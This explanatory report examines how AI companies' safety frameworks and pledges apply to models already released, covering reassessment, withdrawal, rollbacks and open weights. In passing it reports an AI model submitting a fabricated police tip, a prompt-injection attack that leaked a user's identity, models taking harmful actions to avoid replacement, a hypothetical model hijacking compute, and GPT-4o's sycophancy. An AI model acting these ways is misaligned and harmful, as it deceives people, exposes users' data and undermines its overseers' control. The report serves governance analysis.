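Risk can also grow without any gain in capability. One day after Meta released its open-weight model Llama 2 in July 2023, somebody posted a version of one variant with the safeguards removed, according to Paul Scharre's CNAS commentary. Researchers also keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour. In 2026 Anthropic followed up its experiments on blackmail and corporate espionage by describing four more ways frontier models can fail, including altering records and hiding a change to code.

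New tools bring new weaknesses. In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described one in Claude's tool for reading web pages. Claude visited a website where an attacker had placed instructions to identify its user by following links one letter at a time. The links it followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer for the attacker. Testing the model without the tool could not have revealed this weakness.

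Wider use also multiplies rare failures. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in ten million will do so about once a day at ten million conversations a day, and about a hundred times a day at a billion.

The risk from an unchanged model can also fall. Software companies fix the security holes it could find at launch, and people learn to recognise the fraudulent emails it writes. A company can't tell whether the risk has risen or fallen unless it reassesses the model.

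### The false tip in Philadelphia

A case from July 2026 shows how long a released model's mistake can go unnoticed. The mistake happened during one of Anthropic's own evaluations and involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company sells to businesses and developers. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

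On 18 July Claude reached a Philadelphia police site that invites tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the form for a real case, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's account of the instructions, which barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

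Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that the company told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, and called the delay "unacceptable".

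The case shows that a developer can still be surprised by a model it already sells when that model works on live websites with incomplete instructions. Anthropic had chosen the task, written the instructions and kept the logs, yet it took ten weeks to notice the mistake. It could easily take longer to learn of the same mistake in a customer's software. The practical harm was small, and nothing suggests that Haiku 4.5 had become more capable since its release. The case is also not evidence that the model was sending false tips for customers.

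Pledges that cover only the strongest models are also poorly suited to this case. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper lines, and filling in a form doesn't require a frontier model.

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". According to Fortune, Anthropic also said publicly that it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Customers benefit from that change only when they receive a model trained that way, and a pledge that stops at release would not oblige Anthropic to retrain Haiku 4.5, which they already use.

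## How do companies' own safety frameworks treat a model after release?

Signatories of the Seoul pledge committed to publishing safety frameworks, but the pledge did not specify whether a company must withdraw a released model when its safeguards fail. In its May 2025 framework, Anthropic said it would take such a model off the market as a last resort. The version in force in December 2026 contains no such promise, though it requires Anthropic to report regularly on every model it offers to the public. OpenAI mostly ties its assessments to new or changed deployments. All these companies can also rewrite their frameworks while models released under the old versions are still in use.

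### Anthropic in 2025: protect the model or replace it

Until 2026, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched safeguards to capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger protection. By default, a model had basic protections called ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), such as training to refuse harmful requests. A model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic then had to show that determined users could not consistently misuse this ability and that most attackers could not steal the model's weights.

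Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) expressly covered models already on sale. Anthropic promised preliminary assessments "on both new and existing models, as needed", followed by full testing if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met that standard if its performance on risky tasks had risen by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would have raised it, or if six months' worth of further training and better techniques had accumulated. Anthropic counted improved prompting and agent programs among those techniques, so in principle an unchanged model could need re-testing because people had learned to get more out of it. Davidson and colleagues tried to measure these gains.

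In practice, the rule probably affected few older models. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, which was usually its newest, and an older model would seldom seem "notably more capable." The words "as needed" also let the company decide when to check.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, the policy required it to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic then had to bring in the ASL-3 protections, and if it couldn't do so immediately, it had to act "promptly" to reduce the risk in the meantime. It might block certain answers, send questions in one field to a weaker model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. These interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard.

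If even those measures fell short, Anthropic promised to "de-deploy the model and replace it" with one below the threshold. The original model could return once the protections were ready. If the weights were at risk of theft, Anthropic would delete them. It expected to need either step only rarely.

Suppose the hospital from the previous section relies on a model that turns out, a year after launch, to be dangerously good at designing poisons. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would first look for a filter that gave enough protection, and among equally safe options it had to choose the one that changed customers' experience least. The hospital might notice very little, and would lose the model only if no filter worked. This seems a sensible response to the worry about disrupting customers, because it limits the disruption without exempting the model.

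The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, made these decisions. They had to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the trust had to approve the interim measures. The policy did not specify how many days "promptly" meant.

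### Anthropic in 2026: a public report on every model

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists version 3.4, effective 8 July, as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's main duty towards released models is now to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Each report must cover "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, regardless of their release date or rank. The reports must therefore cover Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for as long as Anthropic offers it. They must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally if those models pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an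 earlier report.

For each model in scope, Anthropic has to set out its evidence about what the model can do and how it behaves, the protections in place and the risk that remains, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It also has to disclose noteworthy cases in which its protections departed from what it described last time. These duties require a company to defend its decision to keep offering the model at least twice a year, so it can't rely on a test the model passed at launch.

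The policy still mostly requires Anthropic to explain itself. It sets no expiry date for test results, so Anthropic could reuse a launch-day evaluation in successive reports if it was willing to defend this publicly. Anthropic may also analyse similar models together.

The timing of reports also leaves a gap. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, as it did with a separate risk report on Mythos Preview. It must also publish one within 30 days if a model in internal use turns out to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any analysed before. Neither rule covers the discovery that a model already on sale is better at biology than anyone thought. If outside researchers showed this in September, a month after a Risk Report, the policy would let Anthropic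 wait until February to publish its analysis, though it might well publish sooner.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for any system that can significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, including a system found to have that ability only after release. But it does not promise to withdraw the model if the protections fail. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. It commits more firmly to delaying deployment in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over everyone else with a model capable of automating AI research. But "delay" usually refers to a launch, so this commitment probably would not oblige the company to withdraw a model it had already launched.

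Anthropic's restraint in practice has also concerned launches. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release an internal model that appears to be more powerful than its best public one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace. Such a pause does not by itself affect the models customers already have.

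The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any deployment plans that follow from it. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors create much of the same risk anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review. Otherwise, outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

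### The first two Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and covers the others more briefly. This is a reasonable shortcut for dangerous abilities, because if the strongest model can't help an expert team design a new pathogen, a weaker one presumably can't either.

The shortcut fails for safeguards, because an older model may be both weaker and less protected. Someone planning a poisoning might choose a weaker model that answers over a stronger one that refuses. Anthropic accounted for this by also discussing Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model it kept under the lighter ASL-2 protections, in its section on known chemical and biological weapons. It described Sonnet 4 as widely used and noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Opus 4.6, and judged the overall risk in this category "very low but not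 negligible".

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers models unevenly. Its chapter on misalignment has about a page on models other than Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, though most of Anthropic's customers were presumably using one of those other models. A page may be enough if the same argument applies to all of them, but it isn't a new examination of each.

The regular schedule produced information that a launch-day report could not have included. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed a failure in the protections of models it had already deployed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the filters involved, which are supposed to stop a model from helping anyone build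 a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The February report had listed real-time filters among the ASL-3 protections while they were still not running on those chats.

If a Risk Report is wrong about the safeguards on a released model, the next one can correct it. This is an advantage over a single report at launch, though in this case readers had to rely on Anthropic to find and admit its own mistake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after the August one. He thought Anthropic had disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. He acknowledges that his favourable view depends on the company not having silently left out the worst.

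### OpenAI: a change to the deployment

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also uses thresholds. A model reaches "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development too.

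Under the section on testing scope, OpenAI has to apply all this to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks the existing safeguards report doesn't address. An old model can therefore come back into scope if OpenAI significantly changes how it can be used, for example by letting customers train it further, publishing its weights or adding major features. A small update also counts if it makes the model unexpectedly more capable.

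A change to the model triggers this duty. In the example of the model released in March, the October update that lets it browse the web and run code would probably require a new assessment. An unchanged model would not clearly need one, even if users found a much better way to prompt it. This fits poorly with OpenAI's own view that a one-time test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 doesn't resolve the tension, because it says only that assessment "may" continue after deployment, which allows OpenAI to re-test an old model but doesn't commit it to do so.

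OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a deployment needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | New and existing models | All public models, and the riskiest internal ones | New or updated deployments that might cross a threshold |
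| What triggers a new assessment | A large gain in capability, or six months of accumulated improvements | The calendar, every three to six months | A release, or a significant change to a model or its use |
| If a released model crosses a threshold | Stronger protections, interim measures or, failing both, withdrawal | Stronger protections planned and risk disclosed, but no promise to withdraw | Safeguards must be sufficient before any new or updated deployment it covers |
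| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, with board and trust approval in one case | Company leadership, on an internal group's advice |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the company assesses a frontier model at its first external release and assesses later versions if they bring meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. The framework explicitly ends this process when the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. An older model can therefore drop out of reassessment on the day its successor launches, even if millions of people still use it. The Seoul definition has a similar weakness, except that there a competitor's model ends the duty. An internal governance body decides whether the safeguards are good enough for general release.

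Meta built its February 2025 framework around the decision to release a model. It would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical and keep a high-risk model in-house until it had reduced the risk, with senior leaders making the decision. This focus on release made sense because Meta was then publishing its models' weights and could not recall downloaded copies.

xAI came closest to Anthropic's old promise. In its framework of August 2025, the company undertook to shut a system down temporarily if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe. xAI judges for itself whether that point has come, and by then things would have gone badly wrong. Anthropic's 2025 promise took effect earlier, when the company could no longer show that its protections were adequate.

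### When the framework changes and the model stays

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, when version 2.2 of its safety policy was in force. One threshold in that version was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that crossed it needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 two weeks later.

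The current version of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for entry-level research. The nearest equivalent applies only if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automated research is the probable cause. Losing the entry-level threshold made little practical difference for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's February Risk Report analysed the danger of sabotage at length. The dropped promise to withdraw models mattered more. Someone who chose an Anthropic model in 2025 could expect the company to pull it if its protections against weapons misuse proved inadequate, but by March 2026 the company no longer promised to do so.

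Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finished only after stronger models had come out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most advanced future models. For example, Anthropic (2026) cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

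These are good reasons not to promise unattainable security for future models, but they explain much less well why Anthropic had to drop its promise to withdraw a current one. A company can stop serving its own hosted model without help from rivals or governments. Anthropic also said that the ASL-3 protections had proved feasible at reasonable cost, so it would probably never have had to withdraw a model under that promise.

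The new policy's argument about competition is a better defence. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. The same could be true of a withdrawal. If three competitors sell equally dangerous models, withdrawing one does its developer a lot of harm but hardly hinders a terrorist, who can use another. The argument is weaker when the competitors' safeguards work and only the withdrawn model's have failed, because the terrorist then has no equally useful alternative. Version 2.2 could have dealt with both situations. One of its footnotes allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic did not rely on that exception when it explained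 version 3.0.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, and the company now says it cannot commit unilaterally to everything it recommends for the industry. But version 2.2 also allowed the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust, and it did not promise that a model would keep the terms it was launched under. The wording therefore makes it hard to argue that Anthropic broke a promise. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about how much the promise was worth, because a commitment to withdraw a dangerous product matters most when honoring the commitment has become expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to amend it.

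GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI values the Risk Reports for their transparency, though they still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

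Neither version of Anthropic's policy has a rule about which text governs an older model. However, the Risk Reports cover every public model, including those released before Anthropic had promised any such reports, so the newest version of the policy evidently applies to all of them. For older models, the new duties replace the old ones, whereas grandfathering would keep the terms in force at release.

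OpenAI has also changed its terms in this way. In April 2025 it split up a risk category called "model autonomy". It kept tracking AI self-improvement closely, but it moved a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown to a list of subjects for further research, partly because it did not yet understand that threat well enough. People using a model that OpenAI had released in 2024 had no say in whether the old category still applied to it. METR's comparison of company frameworks lists revision over time as a common element, and companies have good reason to revise, since a policy fixed in 2023 would have been little use for the models of 2026. Anthropic at least makes its changes easy to trace. It keeps a public log and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, so a customer can work out which promises it has dropped since a model's launch.

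## What can a developer still change after release?

A safety framework can only require steps that the developer can take, and after release those steps depend on who controls the running copies of the model. The developer usually controls every copy of a hosted model, but it controls only its own copies of an open-weight model.

Developers have only partial control over some hosted models because a partner also runs copies. Other companies' software uses OpenAI's models through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to a model and returns its answers. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure cloud each run such a service, and they retire models on separate schedules, according to Private DevOps. Azure may therefore still offer a version that OpenAI has withdrawn. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers require any partner holding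 the weights to carry out the developer's safety decisions too.

### Six steps for a hosted model

In the same paper, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published about two months after the first White House pledge, O'Brien and colleagues drew on cybersecurity incident response to sort a developer's options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its abilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting it down. Later work has built on this list, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats it almost unchanged. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on running models, counts four vendors that offer part of a similar set: slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version with notice and, in a catastrophe, shutting down the whole platform.

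The mildest change a developer can make is to rewrite the model's standing instructions. This can take effect within hours and works well for correcting tone or a recurring unwanted behavior. However, the model keeps all its abilities, and a persistent user may get it to ignore the new instructions. Businesses that use the API generally write their own instructions, so a change to the developer's chatbot may not disrupt or protect them.

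Filters check a request before it reaches the model, or an answer before the user sees it. They don't change the weights, so a developer that has built a filter for its newest model can probably use it with an older one. Filters have to work automatically, because once someone has read the design for a pathogen it is too late to block it. They can also block legitimate work, as in the example of the hospital that summarises toxicology reports. Attackers can also adapt to filters. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, people use a leaked model to devise attacks on a stronger hosted model's filters, and they find holes faster than the company can patch them, so the company takes the hosted model offline.

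Limits on users or tools are useful when the model has not changed but people have found a new use for it. In another of the paper's scenarios, a company raises the number of requests customers can send per hour. This makes programs that run the model repeatedly on long tasks practical for the first time, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services. A developer can impose a limit like this almost at once. It can also ban an account or switch off web browsing. But customers lose features they depended on, and some limits cause failures. For example, longer requests stop working if the developer reduces the amount of text the model can take in at once.

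Retraining takes longer, because the developer has to check that the fix works and hasn't caused new problems. It may also be incomplete. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a common method, training on people's ratings of answers, steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

Retraining also creates a problem for customers who rely on a fixed version. Developers sell dated "snapshots" of their models so that software built on one keeps behaving the same way. Retraining a snapshot takes away the version the customer chose and tested, but putting the fix in a new version leaves the faulty one on sale until customers switch. This is probably the hardest choice on the list for an existing model, because the customers who most want stability go longest without the fix.

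A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It can take about a day. It can undo a bad update, but it can't fix a flaw that has been there since launch, because the earlier version has the same fault. In a third scenario from the paper, a company discovers that its model has been hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. The company shuts the model down and refuses to bring back any predecessor until it has checked whether that one might do the same.

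Withdrawing a model stops all use of the developer's own copies, good and bad. According to Private DevOps, requests from software that names a particular snapshot work on the last day and return an error the next. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree beforehand on a substitute, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest exceptions to any contractual guarantee of uninterrupted service, because otherwise the company would be under pressure to bring a dangerous model back.

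OpenAI's terms seem to let it retire models faster in urgent cases. The company gives at least three months' notice before retiring specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, but *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* reports that these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it.

A model is much easier to withdraw before anyone depends on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models once other businesses have built on them. Businesses have usually already built on a model that predates a pledge.

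There is little systematic evidence on how well these steps work. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents and sorted the reported responses. They had to add four categories to an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, including one for corrections and restrictions. But they relied on media reports and did not check whether companies had carried out the responses or whether the responses had reduced the harm. For now, individual cases are more informative, and OpenAI has documented one unusually well.

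### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

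By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Users had the old model back within five days of the first release.

The case shows the value of combining steps, because new instructions took effect first and limited the damage while the slower rollback went ahead. OpenAI was also lucky that a rollback could fix the fault, since the previous version was available and behaved better. A rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

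OpenAI tentatively attributes the flattery to several training changes made at once, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training pushes a model towards answers that earn more reward, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the launch. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add such a test.

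Some pledges impose duties only when a model changes, so their effect depends on which changes count. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. If the company had been bound to re-test the model after any "significant" change, it might have decided in good faith that this one didn't count. OpenAI itself concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", which is a good argument for a low threshold for re-testing.

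### How long it takes to withdraw GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some said that they needed more time to move their work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

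OpenAI's second attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT succeeded. On 29 January 2026, it announced that the model would be removed on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who called for petitions, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

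Protests over GPT-4o's removal went on for months. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal that one campaigner published on 7 October. He asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. OpenAI would no longer have to run the model, but it could not correct or withdraw the model later.

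Businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API. OpenAI removed one version from the API on 17 February 2026, after three months' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. It scheduled the oldest version, from May 2024, for shutdown on 23 October. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) adds that the shutdown included versions that customers had trained further. OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o itself from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). That will be about 17 months after OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT.

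OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o because most people had moved on and did not describe the model as dangerous, so the case is a poor guide to how fast the company could act in an emergency. It is better evidence of the resistance a company can expect, since customers had earlier persuaded OpenAI to bring back a model after a single day. A company that expects a similar reaction may hesitate to withdraw a model for safety reasons, especially if it can't explain the danger publicly without helping people exploit it.

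### Keeping the weights of retired models

A company can stop offering a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", as quoted in haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. This is a rare example of a voluntary commitment that expressly applies to models released before it.

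Anthropic gave several reasons for its commitments on model deprecation. Some customers value a particular model, and retiring it prevents researchers from studying it or comparing it with others. The company also takes seriously the possibility that models have welfare of their own. In its tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic therefore also promised "retirement interviews", in which staff ask a model about its retirement. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. The company still retires models because each additional one takes money and computing capacity to run, but *Model deprecations* says it hopes to make old ones available again someday.

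A developer that keeps the weights of a withdrawn model can release it again or let outside experts test it. Developers also need the weights to properly compare a past release with a standard they adopted later.

A retired model's weights can still be stolen, so a developer has to protect them for as long as it keeps them. Anthropic's May 2025 promise to delete weights at risk of theft was still in force that November. If a retired model's weights had been at risk, the company could not have kept both that promise and its promise to preserve them.

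### What remains once people have downloaded the weights

O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-weight models from their toolkit because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" on them. A downloaded model works without contacting the developer, nobody has a complete list of the copies, and users can remove the safeguards from their copies.

A developer can still take a model's files off the sites that distribute them, but this works less well when many people want the model, which is also when removal is more needed. In April 2024 a Microsoft research team published the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then removed them within about a day because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files and put copies back on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

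A developer can also change the licence. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, attached restrictive terms to the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Terms like these can influence a business that could be sued, but they do little to deter criminals. If the developer tightens the terms later, people who already have the files can usually rely on the ones they accepted.

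The developer can also publish a corrected version, as software companies do with security updates. Careful users may install it, but users who like the old behaviour or have spent months adapting the old version have no reason to. Unlike ordinary software, a set of weights also can't check for updates by itself.

Commitments could also cover companies that run open-weight models for others. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. That is far too much for an ordinary computer, so most people who use the full-size model presumably use someone else's servers. In an appendix that draws on unpublished work by the researcher Lennart Heim, O'Brien and colleagues propose that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent large numbers of chips, help trace who is running a harmful model, and shut it down. These duties could apply even to a model released years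 earlier by a developer that has signed no commitments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the July 2023 pledge and also run large cloud services, so they could accept these duties for models they didn't make.

Monitoring by cloud companies would still miss a good deal, including smaller models that can run without the cloud. A cloud company may know how many chips a customer has rented but not which model is running on them, and tracing an incident to a particular customer could require forensic work.

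### A safeguard that has to come first: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Because so little works after release, the developer of an open-weight model has to build in its most durable protection beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

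Refusals alone might not have been enough, judging by Moonshot's predecessor model, Kimi K3. When the American and British governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

Moonshot compared the new model with a version trained without the cuts, on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

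| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. This put it below a rival that people could already use, so the cuts worked by Moonshot's own standard. But the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. General improvements to the model added far more hacking skill than the filtering removed.

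Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, then published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. Until then, it could still have corrected or withdrawn the model. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends this order for open-weight models near the frontier, with the weights released only after a sufficient period without serious problems. It doesn't define a sufficient period, but twelve days seems short, given that Anthropic took 72 days to notice one false tip in its own logs.

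None of this makes Kimi K3 safer, because people who downloaded it before October still have it, and Moonshot could apply its new training policy only to the next model.

### Does withdrawing an old hosted model achieve much?

Withdrawing a hosted model does little to stop criminals if they can switch to an equally capable open-weight one. O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that open models would catch up with hosted ones and make corrections like this less effective.

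Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

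By this measure, anyone who loses access to a hosted model weaker than the best of early September can download one that is just as good. Nearly every model old enough to raise the question of retroactive pledges is below that level, and GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, is well below it.

The delay varies by ability, however. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long for hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. A company that withdrew a four-month-old model because of its hacking skills might therefore deprive attackers of an ability they couldn't yet get from a model they could download.

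Misuse by determined criminals is only part of the risk. The GPT-4o update harmed people who were using ChatGPT in ordinary ways, and few of them would have rented servers to run an open-weight model with the same fault after its removal. Withdrawing an old model protects its users from accidents, bad advice and unfair treatment, whatever other models are available.

Withdrawing a model is most effective against deliberate misuse in the first few months after release. The model is also likely to be earning the most then, so the company will find it hardest to give up. Two years later, withdrawal costs the company less but gives little protection against anyone prepared to switch to another model.

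### Which duties can a company still meet?

Monitoring is among the duties that depend most on how a company released its model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three main sources of information after release: data on where a model is in use, records of how people use the applications built on it, and reports of incidents. The developer of a hosted model can collect much of the data on location and use itself, while the developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on incident reports and what hosting companies choose to share.

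After release, a developer can add watermarks to all new images from a hosted generator, but not to images people have already saved. With an open-weight generator, the developer can only offer a new version that adds watermarks.

The table covers six duties that a pledge might impose on a model already released.

| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Yes | Yes for the developer's own copy, but not for every altered copy |
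| Report | Yes | Yes |
| Monitor | Yes, though less fully where partners run copies | Partly, through incident reports and data from hosts |
| Secure the weights | Yes, unless someone has already stolen them, and for as long as the company keeps them | No |
| Watermark | Yes for new output | Only in a new version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw | Yes, if partners also end access | Only the developer's own service and download page |

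## How do AI laws treat models that came first?

Because companies can't opt out of a law as they can a pledge, courts are wary of laws that add new consequences to past conduct. They are much less wary of laws about future conduct. The same distinction between past and future conduct separates a strictly retroactive pledge from a continuing duty.

### Completed acts and continuing ones

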